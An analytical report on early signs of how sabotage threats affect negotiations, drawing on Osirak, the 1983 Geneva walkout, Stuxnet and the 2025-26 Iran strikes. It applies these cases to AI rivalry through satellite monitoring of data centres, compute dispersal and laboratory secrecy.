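When Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak research reactor near Baghdad, Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back. It had no talks with Israel to break off, and it stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, kept visiting the Tuwaitha research centre, where the reactor had stood. The first public sign came in a speech on 23 June 1981, when Saddam Hussein called on peace-loving countries to help the Arabs obtain a nuclear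 bomb to counter Israel's.

A leader can make a speech like that without committing to anything, so an analyst would have been right to give it little weight, but it correctly indicated what Iraq would do. In September Iraq released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar after some 20 months of detention, and he went on to lead a secret effort to enrich uranium. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha.

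After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, outsiders took most of a decade to discover Iraq's continuing nuclear weapons work. In March 1990 British customs officers caught a shipment of electronic parts for nuclear triggers on its way to Iraq. The enrichment programme came to light only in mid-1991, when UN inspectors entered the country after the Gulf War and photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. The programme's size surprised them, and The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* uses this as an argument against bombing Iran.

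Iraq's failure to rebuild the reactor was a misleading sign, because anyone watching the ruins could reasonably have concluded that the strike had worked. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such attacks can push a weapons programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

Scholars still argue about what Iraq would have done without the strike. The reactor may not have been very dangerous, because it was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a bomb and diverting its fuel would probably have led to a cutoff in supply. But Saddam might have sought a bomb by another route anyway. The answer matters much less for judging early indicators than for judging the attack, because whatever caused the secret programme, it stayed hidden for ten years from inspectors who regularly visited the same research centre.

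### The Geneva walkout of 1983

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in western Europe from late 1983, unless negotiations over Soviet medium-range missiles made this unnecessary. The talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. Soviet leaders warned that they would leave the talks if the American missiles arrived. The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out the next day.

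Worse signs followed on 24 November, when the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, announced that Moscow would end its moratorium on new medium-range missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union and speed up deployments in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In December Soviet negotiators let the talks on long-range nuclear weapons and on conventional forces in Europe lapse without setting a date for another round. Moscow broke off contact first and announced its retaliation a day later, and outsiders saw both immediately because Moscow wanted them to.

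The better signs came from less important channels. The talks on conventional forces resumed in March 1984, and in July the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add fax machines to their hotline. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, met Ronald Reagan at the White House in September. On 8 January 1985 he and George Shultz, the American secretary of state, agreed to open new talks on nuclear and space weapons, which began on 12 March. In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection.

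After the walkout in November 1983, a forecaster would have been right to lower the estimated chance of a verifiable limit within two years, but wrong to lower it for a limit within five. The shorter period may be the relevant one for AI. If an AI recursion takes only months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a four-year delay in negotiations could last longer than the recursion they were meant to limit.

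Supporters of the deployment say that the missiles produced the treaty. Their best evidence is that its terms were close to the "zero option", which Reagan offered in 1981 and Moscow rejected before any of the American missiles arrived. The Soviet Union also gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, 1,846 against 846.

Others credit Gorbachev, but he cannot explain the decision to return to talks. Gromyko had already announced it under Konstantin Chernenko, and the Communist Party chose Gorbachev as leader on 11 March 1985, one day before the new talks opened. Gorbachev explains the treaty much better, because he accepted intrusive inspections and, in February 1987, dropped the demand that a deal on these missiles wait for limits on Reagan's planned missile defence. Neither of his two predecessors had done that, although they faced the same American missiles.

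Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), put more weight on economic decline, which made retreat attractive to Soviet leaders and helps explain why Gorbachev's ideas won support. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), points to a softer American line, which she dates to January 1984, fourteen months before Gorbachev took over. Unofficial contacts between scientists may also have helped.

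These explanations overlap, and the outcome probably had a combination of causes. The American deployment gave each side something to trade, and Gorbachev was willing to make the trade. But if his accession was decisive, a list of indicators about missile talks would probably have left out one of the best predictors available in November 1983, the health of Andropov, who was 69 and had failing kidneys.

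### Iran during and after Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm designed to damage industrial equipment while hiding the damage from the equipment's operators. Reporting in 2012 attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. Its probable target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need.

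Iran began hiding and dispersing its enrichment work before the Stuxnet worm damaged its centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023) records that on 25 September 2009 American, British and French leaders revealed a second enrichment plant, Fordow, which Iran had been building secretly in the mountains near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant four days earlier, but American officials said it did so only because it knew they had found it. Construction began too early for Fordow to have been a response to Stuxnet, though an observer who learned about the worm in 2010 could easily have presented it as one. Iran may still have been responding to earlier threats of air strikes.

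The first traces of the damage were in the IAEA's quarterly reports. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reviews the counts for one section of the plant, which had 18 linked groups of centrifuges. Twelve groups were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By the report of 18 February 2010, technicians had disconnected 11 groups. The paper concludes that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692.

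They also considered faulty manufacturing, because these machines often broke anyway. Officials close to the IAEA put ordinary failures as high as 10% a year. At that rate, the plant would have lost about 217 centrifuges in three months (8,692 × 0.10 ÷ 4). If the 1,000 failed within one quarter, that was four to five times the usual number. A careful reader of the reports could have noticed something odd by February 2010, but could not have told sabotage from a bad batch of parts. A security expert identified Stuxnet as an attack on an Iranian nuclear site only in September.

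Iran's production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, even as its centrifuges were failing. The number of operating centrifuges fell from 4,920 in May 2009 to 3,772 in September 2010, then recovered to 4,816 by early November (Fox News, 2014). Later that month, inspectors visiting Natanz found that no uranium was going into any centrifuge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran ramps up uranium enrichment despite shutdown* (2010). A Western diplomat told CBS News that the Iranians had quickly replaced broken machines and seemed to be working hard to keep output constant.

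Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence that Stuxnet did damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggests that the worm may even have benefited Iran on balance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports her finding that performance at Natanz improved year on year, with no evident setback. The political scientist Jon Lindsay sees slightly more effect. The Cato Institute quotes his judgement that Stuxnet produced, at best, "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", and notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

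The dispute shows that observers of negotiations can reach different conclusions depending on which measure they choose. The number of broken machines suggested serious damage, but total output suggested little, and Iran could raise output by working harder. Neither figure predicted what happened in the talks.

Diplomatic contact continued after the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted in late November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems with some of them. Iran met the United States and five other powers in Geneva the following month, and again in Istanbul in January 2011. The Istanbul round failed because the six powers rejected Iran's preconditions, which were recognition of a right to enrich uranium and an end to sanctions.

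In June 2011 Iran announced that it would triple production of uranium enriched to 20%, a step closer to weapons grade, and move this work to Fordow. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with cyberattacks on US banks between late 2011 and mid-2013. The attacks may have been retaliation for Stuxnet, but by then Western governments were also cutting off Iran's oil sales and banking, and that alone would have been a sufficient motive.

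In April 2013, after another failed round of nuclear talks with Iran, negotiators said that the two sides remained far apart and scheduled no further meetings. Seven months later they signed an interim agreement that paused much of Iran's nuclear work. By then Iranians had elected Hassan Rouhani as president, on a promise of more transparency, and sanctions had badly damaged the economy. William Burns, one of the American negotiators, also describes in his memoir *The Back Channel* (2019) secret contacts through Oman that began in July 2012. These were the most encouraging sign of the period but, like Fordow earlier, they were hidden from the public, which learned of them only in November 2013, 16 months after they began.

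Lindsay argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact, meaning that neither side wants open war. Stuxnet is therefore a useful precedent for quiet sabotage of AI projects, low on the escalation ladder, but a poor one for declared threats or missile strikes.

### Iran since June 2025

The 2025 attacks on Iran began during negotiations. The Iran Primer's *Timeline* lists five rounds of talks between the United States and Iran from 12 April to 23 May, with a sixth due on 15 June. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran responded that it would open a new enrichment plant in "a secure location". Israel attacked the next day, and the sixth round never took place.

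Iran retaliated against Israel with about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones over the following days. On 21 June, American bombers struck the nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at the one at Isfahan. Two days later Iran fired 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, one for each bomb the United States had dropped, after giving enough warning to empty the base. On 2 July it suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The signs appeared publicly within three weeks, in this order: an announcement of dispersal, a break in contact, retaliation and secrecy.

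Iranian officials still said they wanted to talk. On 30 June the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, made negotiations conditional on an assurance that the United States would not attack while they were under way. In September he and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on steps towards new inspections. That agreement collapsed after European governments had brought back UN sanctions, so the bombing was not the only cause.

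Araghchi's condition failed its first test. PBS's *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* (2026) reported on 24 February that talks were due in Geneva that Thursday, 26 February, and that the United States had assembled its largest force of warplanes in the region for decades. American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February. This was the second time in nine months that an attack came within two days of the date of a planned round of talks. Both times, anyone who treated the upcoming talks as a good sign was badly wrong, because most observers were not watching the side that would decide whether to attack. In February, the build-up of warplanes was a better indicator than the scheduled talks.

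An April ceasefire between the United States and Iran led to a memorandum in June. Outlook India's *US-Iran Interim Deal Faces First Test After Switzerland Peace Talks Postponed* (2026) reports that the memorandum extended the ceasefire by 60 days so that the two sides could negotiate over Iran's nuclear programme. Within about a week, an Iranian diplomat said that inspectors could visit nuclear sites only after a final deal (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026, *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal*). The United States suspended its naval blockade of Iranian ports on 18 June and resumed it on 13 July, according to the Russian magazine Expert. The refusal of early inspections had correctly suggested that the agreement would fail, but perhaps by luck, since The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026)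 attributes the collapse to a dispute over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Just before the 2025 attack, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The IAEA cannot say where that uranium is now. It also does not know the exact location of the plant that Iran announced on 12 June 2025, according to *Iran* (Libnanews, 2026). Inspectors were due to visit that plant on the day Israel attacked.

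Iran told the IAEA that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency complained that critics have reversed cause and effect. Blaming the military threat suits Iran, which had restricted inspectors' access before it was bombed and had failed for years to explain traces of uranium found at several sites.

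The difference between sites gives the Iranian account some support. Inspectors kept access to Bushehr, which the strikes left undamaged, and lost it at the bombed plants. But Bushehr runs on Russian fuel and holds few secrets, so Iran would probably have let inspectors in there anyway. Observers of AI projects would want to make a similar comparison between threatened and unthreatened facilities.

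Grossi said in October 2026 he saw no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The same observation about Osirak in the 1980s was true but deeply misleading. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes a more worrying sign in the IAEA's November report: regular vehicle traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran probably stores its enriched uranium. Iran could be moving the material or just maintaining the site, and only an inspection could determine which.

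Official contact has nearly stopped. JD Vance, the American vice-president, wrote to Tehran to propose direct talks, and Araghchi called the letter positive but saw no need to meet. On 12 November President Trump told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters, and on 1 December he said that the United States no longer sought any deal. Qatar said the same day that mediators were still in touch with both governments. The talks of 2012 were secret, so the public silence now does not rule out private contact. For now, though, the suspension of inspections in July 2025 looks like an accurate early sign of this breakdown. The Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* includes a May 2026 assessment that the military operations may have ruined the chances of an effective nuclear deal for years.

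### How long each kind of sign took

The order of signs differed from case to case, so an observer of AI rivalry should not expect a fixed sequence from secrecy to retaliation. The delay before each type of sign became public was more consistent. The signs that appear first are mostly ones that governments choose to display. Speeches, walkouts and cancelled meetings became public within days. Damaged equipment took up to about three months to appear in the Natanz reports, and appeared only because inspectors were counting it. Secret programmes and talks stayed hidden for between 16 months and ten years.

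A public break in contact therefore justifies a prompt but small change in the estimate of negotiation prospects. It is worth reassessing some months later and checking the less important channels, which may resume first. In 1984, talks on conventional forces resumed ten months before the agreement to reopen nuclear talks. The inspection at Bushehr in September 2026 might have been a similar sign for Iran, but nothing had followed from it by December.

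Four cases are too few to show how reliable any sign is. Contact broke openly in two of them, and a verified agreement has followed one of those breaks. If we start by treating every rate as equally likely, one agreement after two breaks leaves a 95% range of about 9% to 91% for how often an agreement follows a break. Two of the four cases also concern the same Iranian programme, whose managers in 2025 remembered Stuxnet, so those two are not independent.

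The choice of cases makes the problem worse, because these episodes are famous for what came after them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes attacks on nuclear facilities as relatively rare, even in a survey that includes little-known ones. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. No revival of the programme or negotiation is known to have followed, so the case seldom appears in arguments about how threats affect diplomacy, and threats that worked quietly are even harder to find.

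AI also differs from a weapons programme in ways that affect these early signs. Companies may move training work or stop publishing for commercial reasons, which had no equivalent at Natanz. The IAEA's reports gave observers a count of centrifuges from before the damage, but nobody publishes quarterly counts of working AI chips from inside data centres. Iran's suspension of inspections in July 2025 was a clear, dated signal because a treaty obliged Iran to accept them. Neither the United States nor China has such an obligation for AI, so neither can send that signal.

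## Hardening and dispersal of AI compute

Outsiders can watch AI compute without a treaty, because the buildings that house the chips are large enough to see from orbit. A government that expected sabotage would have reason to harden its AI compute against physical or digital attack, or to disperse it over many sites so that no single attack would stop a project. These changes are hard to interpret, because companies also make them to find electricity, keep customers and save money.

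### How outsiders watch data centres

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains a free database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers learn of a site from news, company announcements or social media, then study it using satellite images, permits and company documents. Together, cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

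The cooling equipment also reveals the size of the site, because the electricity that computers use turns into heat. The researchers estimate IT power, the power that reaches the computers, as

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit stated. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They expect 80% of their estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. From the power and the likely type of chip they work out the amount of compute, and express it as the number of Nvidia H100 chips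 that would match its performance.

Permits often give earlier information than satellite images. American developers need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications can include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Company statements are less dependable, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel neared completion only around August. Permits can also understate what is on a site. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a Memphis site where Elon Musk's company xAI had permits for 15.

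Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers, the best public list of AI compute, began with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* now lists 99, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. The largest is Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

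This growth in coverage can look like dispersal. The five largest sites hold about 4.4 GW, or 28% of the tracked total. If researchers found twenty more sites of 50 MW each, that share would fall to 26% even though no chips had moved. The problem is worse for China because the database's minimum site size is lower abroad than in the United States. An observer should follow the same set of sites over time, and not count newly found ones as evidence of dispersal until images show when construction began.

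China also publishes fewer of the documents that make American sites easy to interpret. Chinese substations are often inside a building, which an analyst used to American sites might mistake for protection. It is even harder to establish what happens in the data halls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute unless sellers have to identify their customers.

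Still, outsiders can follow a large Chinese site closely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces a campus in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to its first working building in June 2025. The analysts based their judgment that the building was running partly on coloured blurs, which appear in satellite images when cooling fans turn. By August 2026 the campus had an estimated 170 MW of IT power (probably between 121 and 238 MW, given the usual error) and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, about one-eighteenth of the compute at Colossus 2.

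Workers cleared the land 17 months before Hendrycks and his co-authors published their proposal in March 2025, and the first building opened three months after publication. Anyone who dated the site by its opening could have taken it for a response to the threat of sabotage.

### What is visible early and what is not

| Feature | When outsiders can see it | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
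| Choice of site | At land clearing, or earlier from permits | Why the developer chose it |
| Construction | Month by month, until the roof goes on | The final layout inside |
| Power supply | From permits, substations and turbines | How much the site draws on a given day |
| Underground space | During excavation, if an image catches it | Its purpose |
| Digital security | Almost never | Nearly everything |
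| Use of the site | Sometimes, from company statements | Who rents it, and whether they train models there |

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years, so a new building is visible long before it can protect anything. By contrast, a company can tighten access to its models within weeks, and satellites will not detect the change. The quickest response to a threat of covert sabotage is therefore the one outsiders are least likely to notice.

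Satellite images also show construction much better than operation, as FAS points out. Once a site is finished, an image may show little besides parked cars, a sign that staff are present. A data centre training a dangerous model can look the same as one answering customers' questions.

### Training over several sites

Developers have preferred to train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods need far less bandwidth between sites, because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes and continue from a shared version. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation.

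*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse: a single developer linking several of its own data centres, and many participants pooling smaller machines over the internet. Developers already link data centres commercially. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, and quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth over $10 billion for fibre to connect its sites. Such contracts can reveal plans for multi-site training before the buildings are ready.

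A large training run would still be easy to see if it were split across many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* finds it technically feasible to spread a 10 GW training run over 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The average site would draw about 435 MW, more than twice as much as Horinger.

Smaller sites connected by slower links are harder to find but cost more. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as training in one place. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a Chinese claim that a network linking 40 cities reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That network runs on dedicated fibre, so the two figures don't directly conflict, but the 98% figure comes second-hand from a vendor's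 blog and deserves little weight until someone measures it independently.

Forecasts differ on how decentralised training will affect detection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such training is growing about twentyfold a year, but argues that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become physically hard to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling. The pessimistic forecast is more relevant to a frightened government, which may already own the chips and be willing to pay extra to spread them out.

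The size of the sites is therefore some evidence of the developer's motive. A developer that is short of electricity will want a few large sites, because each additional site adds costs, while one that fears attack has more reason to accept many small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 chips divided among 20 data centres, which would force monitors to watch much smaller facilities. The public database is weakest below 100 MW, so dispersal into small sites, which more strongly suggests fear of attack, is also easier to miss.

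Dispersal hinders an attacker more than an inspector. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state hides 20 sites and a rival has an independent 20% chance of finding each one. The rival's chance of finding at least one site is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, and one might be enough to expose a violation. Its chance of finding at least ten, enough to disable half the project, is about 0.3%. However, an inspector who finds one small site still has to prove that it belongs to a forbidden training run, and Rahman doubts that this will always be possible. To verify a treaty that capped a country's total compute, inspectors would need to find nearly all the sites.

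### Ordinary reasons for the same signs

Companies were planning to train models across multiple sites before anyone proposed MAIM. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) attributed the plans to limits on power, permits and construction time at a single location. Power is a better explanation in the United States than in China. Epoch AI (2025) calculates that 30 GW of data centres would take about 5% of the average load on the American grid but only 2.5% of that on China's.

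China has reasons other than protection from attack to build data centres inland. Since 2022, its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme has steered them towards inland regions with cheap land and energy, and Horinger is one of the places it designated. Inland sites are also further from American warships, but the programme began three years before the MAIM proposal. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* records that Alibaba had already opened a large facility in Zhangjiakou, north-west of Beijing, in 2016.

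A shortage of chips also pushes Chinese companies to seek compute abroad. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of the memory used in AI chips, its output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A Chinese company that rents computers in Malaysia, where American rules permit it, spreads its compute over several countries for a commercial reason.

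Local regulation also produces odd layouts. According to TechSpot, xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Cloud companies also put computers near their customers to respond faster, and keep duplicates elsewhere in case of fire or flood.

Model theft is probably the most confusing cause of hardening, because protection against thieves also hinders foreign saboteurs, and a company would want most of that protection even if no government had ever considered attacking its projects.

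### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026 a state's drones hit data centres, which gave owners another reason to protect them. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) dates the strikes to the early hours of 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. At the time, the magazine could not say whether Iran had targeted Amazon.

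Amazon told customers to move their data and traffic out of Bahrain and the UAE within days, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The wider disruption was limited. The company divides each region into at least three separate zones so that others can take over when one fails, but zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other. In September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that damage to several zones had effectively taken the Bahrain region offline (Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes ideas for underground sites and drone defences in the Gulf.

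These strikes show the order in which an operator responds to an attack. Customers' data moved first, which satellites couldn't detect, while new kinds of building were still only ideas six months later. The strikes don't test MAIM, because they came in the middle of a war and Amazon's centres served government departments, universities and businesses.

They also make hardening less informative from now on. Before March 2026, an underground commercial data centre in a country at peace would have been unusual enough to need explaining, but now a customer such as a bank might ask for one. This applies most in the Gulf, and less to an isolated training site in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, which has no local customers to reassure.

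### Whether protection calms or alarms

In nuclear theory, protecting weapons from attack usually calms a crisis. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) argued that a country deters attack only if enough of its weapons would survive one to strike back. If too few would survive, each side has a reason to strike first. Submarines at sea reduce this pressure because a country that has them can wait before deciding whether to strike.

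MAIM requires the opposite, because a state can hold a rival's AI project at risk only while the project stays vulnerable. Mazarr's preference for resilience is closer to Wohlstetter's position.

The disagreement is over what a data centre is for. A data centre is a poor match for a missile submarine, since a half-trained model cannot be used to retaliate. Protecting one that mainly supports the economy removes a tempting target and threatens nobody, but protecting one that is about to produce a system that could disarm other countries looks more like shielding a first strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that states have a motive for preventive war if they believe AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, particularly when the owner cannot credibly promise not to use it for domination.

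If a developer secures its project against spies and hackers, the lower steps of the escalation ladder stop working and a rival can threaten only military attack. That threat is harder to believe, and much more dangerous if the rival means it. Good digital security could therefore deprive MAIM's supporters of the moderate pressure they expect to bring rivals into negotiations. It could also help talks slightly, because a government that trusts its own security is less likely to blame a foreign saboteur when a training run fails by accident.

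Concealment is bad for talks under either theory, because a hidden site casts doubt on any declared list of sites and on any limit that depends on that list. An owner can still declare a hardened site, and inspectors can count the chips inside it. Whether the owner of a hardened data centre admits that it exists is therefore the useful indicator.

### Arnold's doubts about observation

All of this assumes that rivals can learn something useful by watching each other's compute. Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, doubts that they can learn enough for MAIM to work. He argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because better algorithms can achieve more with less hardware. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost considerably less to develop than American rivals spent and surprised senior officials in Washington. He adds that a breakthrough could come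 faster than spies can report it, and that many laboratories with several sites each would be hard for any intelligence service to cover. Heavier spying would also raise tensions, he argues, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal the rival's work.

Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledged part of the problem and suggested that AI tools could help with verification once development needed less compute. Arnold replies that these tools don't exist yet and may come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that a recursion would take months to years, but this answers Arnold's worry about speed only if the estimate is right.

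Arnold is persuasive about capability, since nobody could have inferred R1's performance from an overhead photograph of a data center. His argument is weaker for a recursion, which would need a lot of compute however efficient its algorithms were. His point about scattered development is also partly a forecast. Meanwhile, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

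An observer of negotiations has an easier task than a saboteur because the observer only needs to know whether a project's owner has begun to protect or hide it in a way that ordinary business can't explain. The observer doesn't need to know how close the project is to superintelligence.

### A telling pattern, and how to score it

If threats were leading developers to harden or disperse their compute, the first sign would be a change of plan after an explicit threat. Completed buildings are not useful evidence of this, because their owners usually designed them years earlier. A better sign would be a developer that stops work on a half-built site and redesigns it at great cost, while leaving its ordinary cloud centres unchanged. A pause alone may be unrelated to any threat. The second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site paused in January 2025, two months before the MAIM proposal. If work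 had stopped in April instead, someone would almost certainly have linked the pause to the proposal.

The protection would also have to cost more than customers or insurers would plausibly pay. One reference point is the threefold cost of training over slow links, which a company with plenty of power and land at its main campus has little commercial reason to accept.

Concealment would connect hardening and dispersal to talks. Epoch AI records that in September 2026 a local government publicly announced that another building at Horinger had passed its completion filing. If such announcements stopped for AI sites within weeks of an American threat, but continued for ordinary data centres in the same province, that would be a much quicker sign than any new construction.

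Suppose, as a guess, that the full pattern (a changed plan, unexplained cost and concealment) has a probability of 15% if threats harm talks, 5% if they help and 4% if they do nothing. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, seeing the pattern would raise the probability that threats harm talks to 0.15 ÷ 0.24, or about 63%, compared with 37% for the plain dispersal in the earlier example.

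| Criterion | More large sites | Unexplained protection and concealment after a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | One to 3.6 years from first work to operation, often too slow | Weeks for missing announcements, months for redesigned sites |
| Reliability of observation | Good above 100 MW in the United States, fair in China | Poor, since concealment is part of the pattern |
| Diagnosticity | Close to none | A likelihood ratio of 3 for harm over help, on guessed figures |
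| Resistance to manipulation | High for the buildings, low for claims about their purpose | Moderate, since a redesign is expensive to fake but silence is free |

By late 2026, neither country's visible construction showed hardening or dispersal. American developers kept building larger single sites, and Huawei was expanding a campus whose cooling towers could be counted in satellite images. A supporter of MAIM might welcome this, because the theory recommends big, exposed data centres, but a simpler explanation is that the builders don't expect an attack. This is only modest evidence that the threats have had no effect, because small sites and better digital security could have escaped notice.

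## Secrecy in research, models and staff

Satellites cannot detect changes in digital security, but outsiders often notice when a laboratory publishes less, restricts its researchers' travel or turns away foreign customers. They can count or date six such changes, though the records vary greatly in quality.

| Measure | Who records it | Delay before outsiders see it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
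| Technical detail in model reports | Researchers at Stanford University | Up to a year | The scoring criteria change |
| Papers by leading laboratories | Anyone, from the dates and employers on the papers | Months | A count gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one |
| Open-weight releases | The developers, who post the files | None | A company can release most models and withhold its best |
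| Travel limits on researchers | Journalists, from anonymous sources | Weeks to months | Nobody outside knows how many people they cover |
| Security clearances | Governments, if anyone | Often indefinite | Companies also need cleared staff to sell to the armed forces |
| Limits on foreign users | Companies and officials | Hours to days | The reason may have nothing to do with a rival state |

### Reports, papers and weights

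Since 2023, Stanford researchers have scored AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. In the first edition, which covered ten companies, the top scores ranged from 47 to 54 and the lowest was 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average reached 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40.

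Part of that fall comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter requirements for several indicators and added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, bringing the total to 13 companies. If those four averaged 20, a figure invented for illustration, the other nine averaged (13 × 40 − 4 × 20) ÷ 9, or about 49, and the newcomers would account for half of the 18-point drop. DeepSeek and Alibaba are the only well-known Chinese developers in the index, and both are new to it, so it can't show a trend for China yet.

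Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, a drop that the addition of new companies can't explain. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company values it, and less on industry-wide incentives. This is mild evidence against foreign threats as the cause, since a threat of sabotage would affect all the leading American laboratories. American secrecy also began too early for MAIM to have caused it. In 2023, two years before anyone proposed MAIM, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety.

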